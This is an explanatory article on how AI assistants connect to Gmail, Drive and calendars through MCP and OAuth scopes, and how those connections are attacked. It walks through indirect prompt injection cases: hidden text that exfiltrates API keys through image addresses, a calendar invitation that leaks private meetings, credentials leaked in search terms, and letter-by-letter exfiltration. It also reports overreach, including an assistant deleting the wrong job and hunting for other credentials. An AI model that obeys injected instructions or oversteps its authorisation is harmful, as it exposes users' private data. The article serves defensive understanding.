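# Connecting AI assistants to email, cloud drives and code: attacks, overreach and the limits that can be set

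## How an assistant is connected to email, files and code

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which take in text and produce more text. On its own, such a model cannot open an inbox or delete a file, so a person has to act on what it writes. A connector, which some products call an app, lets the assistant read from another service, such as Gmail or Google Drive, or act in it.

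Many connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which assistants find and use the actions that other services offer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released it in November 2024. *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) recounts that MCP was meant to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. Developers had been building every tool from scratch for each new agent, and they quickly took up the shared standard. OpenAI adopted it, and Microsoft moved to build it into Windows. Authentication, in which a service checks that it is opening the right account, came later, and many servers still lacked it in September 2025.

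MCP has grown quickly since then. When it announced a revision of the standard in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use MCP, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Anthropic also reports that Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers and that millions of people use them every day, which is closer to a measure of ordinary use. Google (2026) opened its own MCP server for Gmail, Drive and its other office products to developers on May 1, 2026.

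### Host, client and server

The official overview of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines three parts. The host is the AI application, for example Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers tools, and each tool is one action, such as "search files" or "send message". The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host that connects to two servers runs two clients.

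A server can run on the user's own computer or remotely at a company, where it serves many users over the internet. Claude Desktop, for example, can start a file server on the user's computer that reads local folders. Google's servers for Drive and Gmail are remote. They take a request in MCP's format, carry it out in Drive or Gmail, and turn the answer into text that the assistant can use. MCP itself does not link the Drive server to the Gmail server. The data they return comes together only inside the assistant, which matters a good deal for security.

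### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "find the lease in my Drive and email it to Ana", and the assistant uses Google's two servers.

The user has to give the assistant permission before it can carry out a request, and usually does so well in advance. The user signs in on Google's own page, which lists what the assistant is asking for, and agrees. This exchange follows OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another service without holding the user's password. Google instead issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to each request it sends to Google. The token grants only certain named permissions, called scopes. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* tells developers to request two scopes. One covers only the files that the user opens or creates with the app, and the other, in Google's wording, lets the app "see and download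 all your Google Drive files".

A user who wants help with one lease grants the assistant read access to the whole Drive. Google lists separate Gmail scopes for reading and composing mail. The access token expires after about an hour, but an assistant can also obtain a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without another sign-in. The user consents once, and access continues until someone withdraws it. The assistant can reach only what the user's own account can reach.

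Next, the assistant's client sends each server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns every tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and the inputs it expects. Google's Drive server has 15 tools and its Gmail server has 30. They include tools to trash files, forward messages and create mail filters. The assistant combines the lists into one catalogue for the model. The lease request needs perhaps four of those 45 tools, but the rest stay available while it runs.

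The model now picks a tool. It reads the user's sentence alongside the tool descriptions and writes out a tool call. MCP puts such calls in JSON, a plain text format made of named fields. The search for the lease looks roughly like this, with some routine metadata left out:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_files",
    "arguments": { "query": "fullText contains 'lease'" }
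  }
}
```

The "id" lets the assistant match the answer to the question, "name" selects the tool, and "arguments" holds the inputs. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives the search syntax, which can also find files by title or owner, or files shared with the user. None of these fields contains the user's own sentence, so the server can check that the token permits a search but cannot compare the call with what the user asked for.

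The model does not run anything itself, so the host passes its call to the Drive server, which performs the search and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it as more text. If the search turns up a likely file, the model calls "read_file_content", and the text of the lease enters the conversation too. If the user never gave Ana's address, the model can look for it with the Gmail server's "search_threads", which also brings old emails into the conversation. Once it has the address, the model calls "send_message".

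At this last step, a confirmation prompt should ask the user to approve the message before it is sent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but does not require it. Google's servers prompt for approval before sensitive actions such as sending mail. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, except in Auto mode, where an automated check replaces the user's approval.

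### From answering to acting

People have lost time and money by trusting a chatbot's wrong answers, but a chatbot that only answers has no effect until a person acts on what it says. When a connector lets an assistant make changes or send messages, the assistant acts first and the user finds out afterwards, if at all. The user can spot a bad summary of a lease by opening the file, but if the assistant sends the lease to the wrong Ana, correcting it in the chat won't get the lease back.

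Olvera points out that even when an assistant only reads connected email and documents, their contents enter the context window, the text from which the model produces its answers, and so reach the company that runs the model. When Anthropic's Google connectors retrieve data, Anthropic stores it with the chat, and the user can remove it by deleting the chat.

For a while, many products had the assistant write a draft and the user press send, which served as a confirmation step without anyone having to design one. Claude's Gmail connector worked this way until Anthropic allowed it to send emails. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, noted that users can choose to let replies go out without seeing them first.

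People are tempted to give up approval steps for reasons that have little to do with AI. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* distinguishes connecting the assistant to a service from permitting it to use a given tool there. Tool permissions work like app permissions on a phone, and the group expects them to fail in the same way. Years of cookie banners have taught people to click through such requests. Someone who wants an answer about a lease will tick "always allow" to stop the questions, and that permission will also cover requests they have not yet thought of.

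### Why a model follows instructions it finds

The model reads the assistant's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one continuous text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a file. This training makes that behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence in an email from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably distinguish between instructions based on where they came from.

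The weakness is hard to remove because assistants are more useful when they can follow instructions in the material they read. A user may, for example, ask an assistant to work through the task list in a shared document. Whether the assistant should treat a sentence as an instruction or only as information depends on what the user wanted, which the sentence itself may not show.

An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the assistant will read, such as a document, an email or a tool result. It is called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. In the lease example, the search for Ana's address returns several old messages, and anyone who knows the user's email address could have written one of them. If a message contains an instruction to send some other document to some other address, the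 model may treat that as part of the task, while the user sees only their request about the lease and the assistant's answer to it.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's maker, while prompt injection harms the user. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

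An injection may work on one attempt and fail on another, because a model does not respond identically each time. Filters that look for hostile text make an attack less likely to succeed. In June 2025, Willison criticized products that promise to stop 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. The companies that run these systems have not since declared the problem solved. Google warns in its setup guides for its Drive and Gmail servers that hidden instructions can hijack a session and let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data".

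### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction does not by itself give an attacker anything. To steal data, Willison argues, an attacker needs an assistant with three capabilities at once:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have supplied;
- a way to send information out.

Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The lease request has all three parts, because the Drive holds private files, the inbox holds messages from strangers, and the assistant can send mail. Data can also leave by less obvious routes than email. A tool that fetches a web page or loads an image can send out stolen text in the address it requests, and a link can do the same when the user clicks it.

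Refusing individual dangerous tools works only sometimes. It works when a single tool has all three capabilities, like the MCP server that Willison cites for GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. That server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes. A Gmail connector that can both read and send email also has all three. More often, though, the user combines the capabilities without noticing, by connecting separate tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers, in a post about the labels that servers put on their tools, describe a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code. Calendar access alone would not have been enough, because the attack needed the code tool as a way out.

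The maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the whole session, meaning everything the assistant can read and do in one conversation, rather than on any single server. How safe an email search tool is depends on what else is connected, so reviewing connectors one at a time can miss this risk. For example, if a user runs a read-only Drive connector for months without trouble and then adds a tool that fetches web pages, the Drive connector becomes much riskier even though it hasn't changed.

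When researchers reported thefts of this kind in finished products, vendors usually blocked the route by which the data left, and Willison says almost all of those cases were fixed promptly. A vendor can do this when it chooses the tools, but not when a user picks connectors from several companies. In that case, Willison's only advice is to avoid combining the three conditions at all. The advice is sound, but it would rule out the lease request. The three conditions also cover only theft. An injected instruction to trash every file in a folder doesn't require a way to send data out, so an assistant that avoids the combination can still do serious damage.

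### Attack and overreach

Damage can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the automated check in its coding assistant, lists four reasons why an assistant might take a dangerous action. The lease request could go wrong for any of these reasons.

| Cause | What it means | In the lease request |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The assistant understands the goal but takes a step the user would not approve | It opens the file to anyone with the link so that Ana can read it |
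| Honest mistake | The assistant misjudges how far an action reaches | It replies to an old thread in which Ana is one of twelve recipients |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in a file, web page or tool result redirect the assistant | A message in the inbox leads it to send other documents to a stranger |
| Misaligned model | The model pursues a goal of its own | It copies files for an end that neither the user nor an attacker set |

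Overreach means that an assistant reads or does more than its user authorised, with no attacker involved. It includes both overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Anthropic has published examples from an internal log of incidents. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the assistant looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. In another, the assistant hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it might use. Anthropic published these as illustrations, so they show that overreach happens but not how often. A misaligned model would also overreach, but Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

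The distinction matters when choosing a defence. A scanner that looks for hostile text in documents would have found nothing in either of Anthropic's cases, because there was none. Blocking the action works whatever the cause, and Anthropic built its check on that principle. But someone or something then has to decide which actions to block, and overreach is hard to recognise because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. A user who says "Email it to Ana" has plainly authorised one message to one person. But if the assistant sends a link to the file, Ana may be unable to open it until someone changes its sharing settings, and careful people could disagree about whether the user has already agreed to that change.

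## What Gemini reads from a personal Google account

Gemini, Google's assistant, can read more of an ordinary personal account than its user expected, without any attacker being involved and without going beyond the terms the user accepted. The user may not have realised how much one connection covers, or that a stranger might later read what Gemini found.

### What the user agrees to

Gemini treats Google Workspace as a single connected app. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet as parts of that app. A user who connects Workspace to find a lease therefore also connects their calendar and chat messages.

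Gemini can connect to Workspace only while a setting called Keep activity is on. Turning it off disconnects Workspace, and turning it back on restores the earlier connections. The setting also saves the user's Gemini chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 13 October, Google uses saved chats to improve its services, which includes training AI models, and human reviewers read some of them. In an ordinary chat, then, someone with a personal account can't have Gemini search their email and also keep the conversation out of the material Google uses for training.

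Disconnecting Workspace stops new searches but doesn't delete anything Gemini has already saved. By default, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months. If a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own, because it has already detached the reviewed copy from the account.

Eligible users can also turn on Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use connected data to personalise its answers. Google then draws conclusions about the user and the people in their life, and it acknowledges that the data may concern health, religion or race. Some of those people have only emailed the user and never agreed to this use of their data.

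### When Gemini looks without being told

Google has described the trigger for a search in different ways. In January 2026, Google's *Use & manage connected apps in Gemini* told users that Gemini automatically uses an app if it is available. In March, Google told users to mention Workspace, or a service such as Gmail, in the first prompt of every new conversation, though not in follow-up questions in the same chat. Under the March rule, users can tell from their own prompt that Gemini is about to open the inbox.

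With Personal Intelligence, Gemini can search without the user naming a service. In Google's example, a user asks for a list of restaurants for an upcoming trip, and Gemini might go through their emails for the hotel reservation, the flight itinerary and the restaurants they visited on earlier trips. The instruction to name a service probably describes the ordinary Workspace connection, while the restaurant example describes the personalised one. Users type into the same box either way, so the difference is easy to miss. Gemini searches more widely still in the Drive mobile app, where a new conversation covers Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*.

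Most people who ask about restaurants near their hotel would be glad that Gemini found the hotel in their email. Such a search isn't quite overreach, since the user authorised it in the settings. But they may have done so months earlier, and a casual question can now bring a confidential email into a chat that Google saves. Google tells users to check the sources listed under an answer, but these show what Gemini opened only after the search. To prevent an unwanted search, Gemini would have to ask before first opening the inbox in each conversation.

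### Whether reviewers see connected files

In *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (10 November 2026), O’Shei, who teaches app development at Université Paris 8, accuses Google of quietly reversing a promise. O’Shei writes that when Google launched the Workspace connection in 2023, it guaranteed that human reviewers would never see personal documents and emails. Google now warns people with personal accounts not to connect Drive or Gmail if these contain confidential material, while contracts protect business customers.

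Google's support pages confirm the warning, but it wasn't new in November. By June 2026 Google was already asking users not to connect apps containing "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Its privacy notice of 27 March included a more general warning about anything a user enters into Gemini. These texts don't establish what Google promised in 2023, so the claim of a reversal depends on O’Shei's account and the online repository it cites.

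O'Shei's title also suggests more access than reviewers normally have. They see a portion of the conversations, including prompts, answers, and the summaries and excerpts that Gemini drew from emails and files, and don't browse anyone's Drive. However, Google concedes that when a file is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". A reviewer could easily see all of a one-page lease, for example, if it answers the user's question.

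Before outside contractors see a conversation, Google detaches it from the account and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. O'Shei claims that automated filters routinely miss booking codes and account numbers, but gives no figures. Even if that claim is wrong, some personal information can remain, such as the address on a lease after the tenant's name is removed. Google also makes exceptions when it investigates abuse or when a user sends feedback, such as a complaint about a bad answer, and reviewers may then see some of the inbox itself.

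Business accounts get stronger protection. In its privacy hub for Workspace customers, updated on 6 October 2026, Google (2026) promises that, without permission, it will not have people review customers' content or use it to train models outside the customer's organisation. The contract explicitly restricts training and allows Google to process customer data only on the customer's instructions. The promise covers only qualifying editions of Workspace, not personal accounts with a paid Gemini plan.

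Other companies also distinguish between the connected data and the conversation about it. OpenAI doesn't train its general models directly on data that ChatGPT gets from connected Google apps. It makes exceptions for conversations sent as feedback, anything the user pastes in, and data that appears in ChatGPT's response. The last exception is broad, because an answer about an email usually repeats part of it. Anthropic has a similar exception for Claude's responses if the user has allowed training on their chats. But users of either assistant can refuse training in a separate setting and still search their email.

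### What each Drive permission exposes

Gemini is Google's own product, and users control its access through its settings. An outside assistant has to request OAuth scopes instead. Google defines three main ones for Drive in its developer documentation:

- `drive.file` lets an app see, edit, create and delete only the files that the user opens or creates with it.
- `drive.readonly` lets an app see and download every file.
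- `drive` lets an app see, edit, create and delete every file.

Google recommends the first and classes the other two as restricted. Google's terms require developers who want a restricted scope to go through verification and a security assessment.

Suppose a Drive holds 10,000 files and the user wants to know the deposit in one lease. With `drive.file`, the user first selects the lease in a file picker.

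| Scope | Files the assistant could read | Existing files it could change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| `drive.file` | 1 | 1 |
| `drive.readonly` | 10,000 | 0 |
| `drive` | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are upper limits. An assistant with `drive.readonly` might open only two or three files to find the deposit, but the permission allows it to open all 10,000. The limit matters if an attacker hijacks the assistant or the assistant misreads the request, because it could then open files the task doesn't require.

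`drive.file` exposes the fewest files, but it would let the assistant delete the lease, which `drive.readonly` would not. To answer a question about a deposit, the assistant needs permission only to read one file, and none of the three scopes is that narrow. The user has to rely on a confirmation prompt or on the assistant having no tool for deleting files.

### What ChatGPT and Claude request

ChatGPT's Drive connector requests broad access. OpenAI's *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese edition of its help page on Google apps, lists `drive.readonly` and two other read permissions, for file details and for the record of activity in the Drive. It also lists the full `drive` scope, for creating, updating, sharing, moving, uploading, copying or deleting files. For Gmail, ChatGPT requests `gmail.modify`, which Google also classes as restricted.

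In a company workspace, ChatGPT requests only the scopes that its enabled actions need. If an administrator disables every action that changes files, ChatGPT no longer needs the full scope. In the example, it could still read all 10,000 files but not change any of them.

It is less clear which Drive permissions Claude gets. In its guide to the Drive connector, Anthropic says that Google builds and runs it, but names no scopes. The best evidence is Google's setup guide for its Drive server, which covers Claude and lists two scopes, `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`. With those, Claude could read all 10,000 files but change only the ones the user had opened or created with it. But Anthropic's help page also lists sharing, moving and trashing files among the things Claude can do. If Claude can trash a file that the user never opened or created with it, then by Google's definitions it must have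 the full `drive` scope. Users can check what they are granting on Google's consent screen.

xAI, the maker of Grok, publishes a similar list for its Drive connector. It includes read access to everything, with the full scope as an option for writing. Broad read access seems to be the norm for assistants that search a Drive.

### How much an assistant needs to see

Broad access is useful because an assistant can search only what it can see, and people often ask for help because they don't know where something is. Google's help page suggests asking Gemini to find the most recent lease in Drive and check the deposit. With `drive.file`, the user would have to find the lease first, and by then they could read the deposit themselves. Comparing several leases, or noticing that a newer one exists, also requires access to files the user didn't think to pick. Google warns business administrators that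 features such as email overviews or calendar scheduling may work less well if they stop Gemini from searching a service.

The case for narrow access is that most of those files will never matter to the task, yet a mistake or an attack can reach all of them. The calendar attack on Gemini would matter far less if the assistant could see only one file. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google similarly tells developers not to request broad access if their app only handles specific files that the user uploads, downloads or deletes. There is a case for giving broader access to an assistant that searches the whole Drive, but users often ask the same assistant to summarise a single file, and it keeps its broad access for that job too.

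Many people would do better to pick files by hand and connect the whole Drive only when they need to search it. Claude users can attach individual Drive files to a chat, which limits what Claude is given, but they have to connect the Drive first, so Claude could still reach the rest of it.

A separate account narrows both. Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail*, a guide to a version of Claude that teams share, advises companies to create a dedicated Google account for Claude. That account has access to nothing until someone shares particular folders with it. An individual could do the same by sharing one folder of household papers with a second account and connecting only that account. If the folder held 40 files, the assistant could search those but not the other 9,960. The user has to keep the folder up to date, which many won't bother to do.

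### When a copy falls behind the original

Scopes limit what an assistant can fetch, but they don't govern copies it has already made. Microsoft examined this problem by comparing how four assistants read files in SharePoint, its service where many companies keep shared documents. It tested the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with Copilot, which Microsoft itself sells. On 18 May 2026 its testers gave each assistant a link to the same file and asked for a summary, and they repeated this under different permissions and security labels.

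Some connectors fetch a file from SharePoint when the user asks for it, and SharePoint checks the user's permission at that moment. Others copy the files into an index on the assistant company's servers, which makes searching faster. Microsoft notes that when ChatGPT and Gemini use these copies, access depends on the SharePoint permissions at the last sync.

Suppose the index syncs on Monday night, and on Tuesday morning a manager removes an employee's access to a salary file. SharePoint immediately blocks the employee from opening the file. But the index still holds Monday's permissions, so the assistant may keep answering the employee's questions about salaries until the next sync. Microsoft calls this gap a "stale permissions window" but didn't measure how long it lasts. The length depends on how often the connector syncs and how much it updates each time.

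Microsoft's explanation of the lag is plausible regardless of who sells the product, but some of its other results deserve more caution. In one test, Copilot refused to process a sensitive file while the other three assistants summarised it. The testers had set up that file's policy specifically to block Copilot, so its failure to stop the others is not very surprising. When the user had no permission to open a file, and no special restriction applied to the site, none of the four could read it.

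Products have also changed since May. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that an ordinary connection to a Google app doesn't automatically create a personal synced index and that individual users can no longer sync Google apps, though administrators can still set up an index for a whole workspace. An individual who connects Drive to ChatGPT should therefore not face this lag, but this doesn't apply to SharePoint.

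Google warns of a similar delay on personal accounts. After someone deletes or changes an email or file, Gemini's answers may not reflect the change for days. Assistants that fetch files on request avoid an outdated index, but some of the content can still remain in past chats. If a Claude user loses access to a document they had added to a chat, Claude removes the preview but keeps the conversation, including anything it had already written about the document.

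## Hidden instructions in a shared document and a calendar invitation

An assistant with broad access to someone's files can search them for an attacker as easily as for their owner. Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on ChatGPT with a single document at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. In January 2026, another security company, Miggo, disclosed an attack on Gemini that used a calendar invitation. OpenAI and Google have since fixed the flaws. The two attacks sent data out by different routes, so the fix for one would not have stopped the other.

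### A stolen key in an image address

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, which shares its name with the attack, describes an attacker who wants the API keys in someone's Google Drive. An API key is a kind of password that one program uses to log in to another. The attacker adds instructions in tiny white type to a harmless-looking document. The text looks like blank space to a person, but ChatGPT reads it.

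The attack began when the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. In the hidden text, Zenity told ChatGPT to search the connected Drive for keys instead, put them in the address of an image, and not mention the search. Because ChatGPT may refuse requests for keys, Zenity added a story about a developer with a deadline.

The keys could leave this way because the user's browser loads pictures without waiting for a click. When ChatGPT includes a picture in an answer, it writes the picture's address, and the browser immediately requests the picture from the server at that address. The server receives the whole address and usually keeps a record of it. An address can end with extra values, which websites normally use for things like choosing a picture's size. If ChatGPT puts a key there, the server receives the key along with the request.

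OpenAI had known about this route since early 2023, when Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes on the site Embrace The Red, reported it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, fixed it that May. OpenAI followed in December with a filter called `url_safe`. ChatGPT's app sent a picture's address to the filter and loaded the picture only if the address passed. At first OpenAI left the filter out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

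The filter stopped Zenity's first attempt, which used an address on a service for testing software. Zenity then moved its picture to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service, and the filter let it through. Azure's customers can log every request for their files, including any extra values in the address, so the keys appeared in Zenity's log.

OpenAI hadn't explained how `url_safe` checked addresses, but it evidently accepted Azure addresses in general. Microsoft runs Azure, but an attacker can rent space there and read the log. Other products have had the same flaw. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (2026) describes one case, the email assistant Superhuman, which could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An email with injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form.

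### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two more reasons to distrust lists of approved sites. Many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false warnings, and people learn to click through them.

OpenAI now checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, with no access to anyone's chats or accounts. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already found it. An address with a stolen key added to the end should fail this test, because it didn't exist until ChatGPT wrote it. When an address fails, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from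 the conversation.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw Zenity had shown. Rehberger dates the stronger version of the filter to about August 2025, though OpenAI didn't explain it publicly until January 2026. The change removed the means of sending data out, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. He thinks this condition is generally the easiest of the three to remove. Users could still search their Drive and upload other people's documents.

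The Decoder also notes that the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. That could still be enough to steal an API key, which may be only a few dozen characters long but give access to an entire service.

The user in Zenity's demonstration had connected their Drive and asked for a summary of one file. They were not asked to approve a search for keys or a request to an outside server. The answer contained a picture and no summary, which looks more like a glitch than a theft. An approval prompt before ChatGPT searched the Drive would have revealed the attack, because summarising an uploaded file doesn't require looking at any others.

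It is less clear how much the victim had to do. Zenity called the attack "0click", but its walk-through begins with an upload. The Decoder reports that an attacker could share the document with the victim and wait for the assistant to find it while answering an ordinary question, such as a request to summarise a meeting. That is plausible, since a Drive search can return files that others have shared with the user. Zenity also warned that a malicious employee could plant hidden text in many of a company's documents and wait for colleagues to upload one.

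### An invitation that lay dormant

Miggo's attack on Gemini didn't need an outside address. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions in ordinary language. Nothing happened when the invitation arrived, and the victim didn't have to click on it.

The instructions took effect when the victim asked Gemini a question such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the titles, times, guests and descriptions of that day's events, including the attacker's text. According to CyberInsider, the attacker instructed Gemini to summarise all the meetings on a given date, including private ones, and to create a new event titled "free" with the summary in its description. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) adds that Gemini then gave the victim a harmless reply such as "it's a free time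 slot".

This reply was all the victim saw in the chat. The new event appeared in their calendar, leaving a record of what Gemini had done, but few people would open an event called "free" to read its description. The victim had let Gemini use their calendar, but their question required only reading it, not creating an event. If Gemini had shown them the event and its description before saving it, they would have seen their private meetings in it.

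A filter that looks for suspicious wording would have found little to flag. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo points out that the text could plausibly have been a request from the user. People do ask Gemini to summarise their day and create events, but these requests were harmful because a stranger had written them.

Google knew that invitations could carry hidden instructions, because its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had named them alongside emails and documents seven months earlier. Nassi, Cohen and Yair had also used the titles of calendar events to inject instructions into Gemini in 2025. Their injection lasted for one session, whereas Miggo's stayed in the calendar until the victim asked about the day of the event.

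### Who could read the new event

OpenAI's rule about public addresses would not have stopped this attack, because Gemini made no request to an outside server. It created one event in Google Calendar, which it routinely does for users. The data leaked only if the attacker could read that event.

Reports differ on how often that was possible. The Hacker News quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see the event in "many enterprise calendar configurations". TechRepublic writes of "some workplace calendar setups", and SecurityWeek mentions no such condition. According to Google's documentation, a company's administrator can choose one of three defaults for how employees see each other's calendars, although employees can change the setting for their own. A colleague who had sent the malicious invitation would have seen the following:

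| Default inside the company | An ordinary meeting | A meeting the user marked private | The event Gemini created |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Only free/busy information | A busy period | A busy period | A busy period |
| Share all information | Full details | No details | Full details, including the summary |

The attack therefore worked best for someone inside the same company whose colleagues shared all their calendar information. Such a person could already read most of the victim's meetings, but the attack also revealed the private ones, because Gemini copied their details into an event that wasn't marked private.

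The attack was harder for outsiders. Google says that where a company limits external sharing to free/busy information, people outside see only that the user is busy. An outside attacker would have needed a calendar whose owner shared full details with them or with the public. This version of the attack posed little risk to someone who shared a personal calendar with nobody.

Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, but the press accounts don't describe the fix, so it isn't clear which of the three conditions it removed. Asking the user before creating an event would stop data from leaking this way, but would add a click each time someone wants an appointment. Google could also have Gemini mark its new events as private by default, which would protect people who never read the confirmation prompt.

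Writing to the user's own account can also be one step in leaking data. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that could email the user's own inbox without asking. Although the user was the only recipient, an injected instruction could put an image from an outside server in the message. When the user opened it, the request for the image could send that server download links for the user's files. Blocking outside images would have prevented this leak but not Gemini's.

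### Search terms that carry data

Removing Gemini's ability to create events would have stopped Miggo's attack. A read-only connector may still leak private data, however, because the search provider receives the search terms. If a user asks an assistant whether the deposit in their lease is normal for the area, a useful web search might include the street, the size of the flat and the deposit amount, all taken from a private file.

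Rehberger tested this in 2025 with ChatGPT's deep research, a mode that searches many sources on its own, often for more than ten minutes, before writing a report. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* explains that OpenAI at the time accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it offered exactly two tools, one for searching and one for fetching a result. Rehberger credits OpenAI for this restriction, which kept deep research away from custom tools that could change or delete data.

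Rehberger built an MCP server that met the requirement and logged everything it received. The other source was Linear, which software teams use to track tasks. Rehberger asked for a table of all open issues from ChatGPT, which proposed a plan and asked whether to search both sources. To make a leak more likely, Rehberger had tried planting instructions in a Linear ticket and in a tool description on the test server.

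ChatGPT then sent information from the Linear tickets to the test server as search terms. One query combined details of a live service with its login credentials, which ChatGPT had gathered from several tickets. The server's operator received the credentials even though the "search" tool worked as OpenAI required.

Another leak nearly happened by accident. One of the tickets still contained hidden instructions that Rehberger had forgotten from an old test of a different product, and ChatGPT began looking for a way to post a message on Slack. The main test used planted instructions, so it doesn't show how often private data ends up in search terms when nobody is attacking. But OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT could use information from connectors in its web searches, and Rehberger found that these searches went to Bing and Shopify.

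The user in this test had approved both sources and the plan, but nobody had asked them to approve sending data from one source to the other. ChatGPT listed its steps in a side panel, including what it sent to each tool. Someone who watched the panel throughout might have noticed the credentials, but only after the server had received them.

OpenAI has since extended its check on addresses, now called Safe Url, to searches and page visits in deep research, according to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). When the check detects that ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the step and has ChatGPT try another way. This reduces the risk of a leak, but data can still get out if the user approves. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a query to a custom connector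 counts as a search. Rehberger's advice covers that case too, because he recommends against connecting a private source, such as an inbox, in the same research task as a server of unknown origin. Following this advice removes both the untrusted content that such a server can supply and the route it provides for sending data out.

### Spelling out data one letter at a time

The security company Radware found another way around OpenAI's restrictions in September 2025 and called it ZombieAgent. It built on ShadowLeak, Radware's earlier attack on deep research, which OpenAI had already fixed, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*. By the time of ZombieAgent, OpenAI had forbidden ChatGPT to add to or otherwise change an address it found in a message before opening it.

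Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attacker could get data out without breaking that rule. The attacker emailed the victim instructions and a list of addresses, one for each letter and digit. When the victim next asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email, found the private information the attacker wanted, and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses in order. To send the name "Ana", it would open the address for A, then N, then A again. ChatGPT never altered an address, but the attacker could read the name from the server's log.

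The victim had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked for help with their mail. Radware says the data had been stolen before the victim saw any of the content. ChatGPT opened the web addresses from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and their employer's network had no record of it.

OpenAI's later rule about public addresses makes letter-by-letter leaks harder, because its crawler must already have found every address the attacker uses. Rehberger warns that this won't much hinder someone who owns a website, since it may well already have 36 indexed pages, enough for the alphabet and ten digits. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should also refuse to open the same address twice in one session, so that an attacker would not receive the second A in "Ana". But Radware had used a separate set of addresses for each position in a block of text, which avoids repeats. A block of 20 characters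 would then need 720 addresses, all of which the crawler would have to know. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges that letter-by-letter leaks remain possible.

Claude's web tool had a related weakness. It could open addresses that the user typed or a search returned, and it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a site whose links led from letter to letter, and had got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following them. Claude had those details in its memory of earlier chats, so the attack didn't need a connector. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

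### Instructions saved in memory

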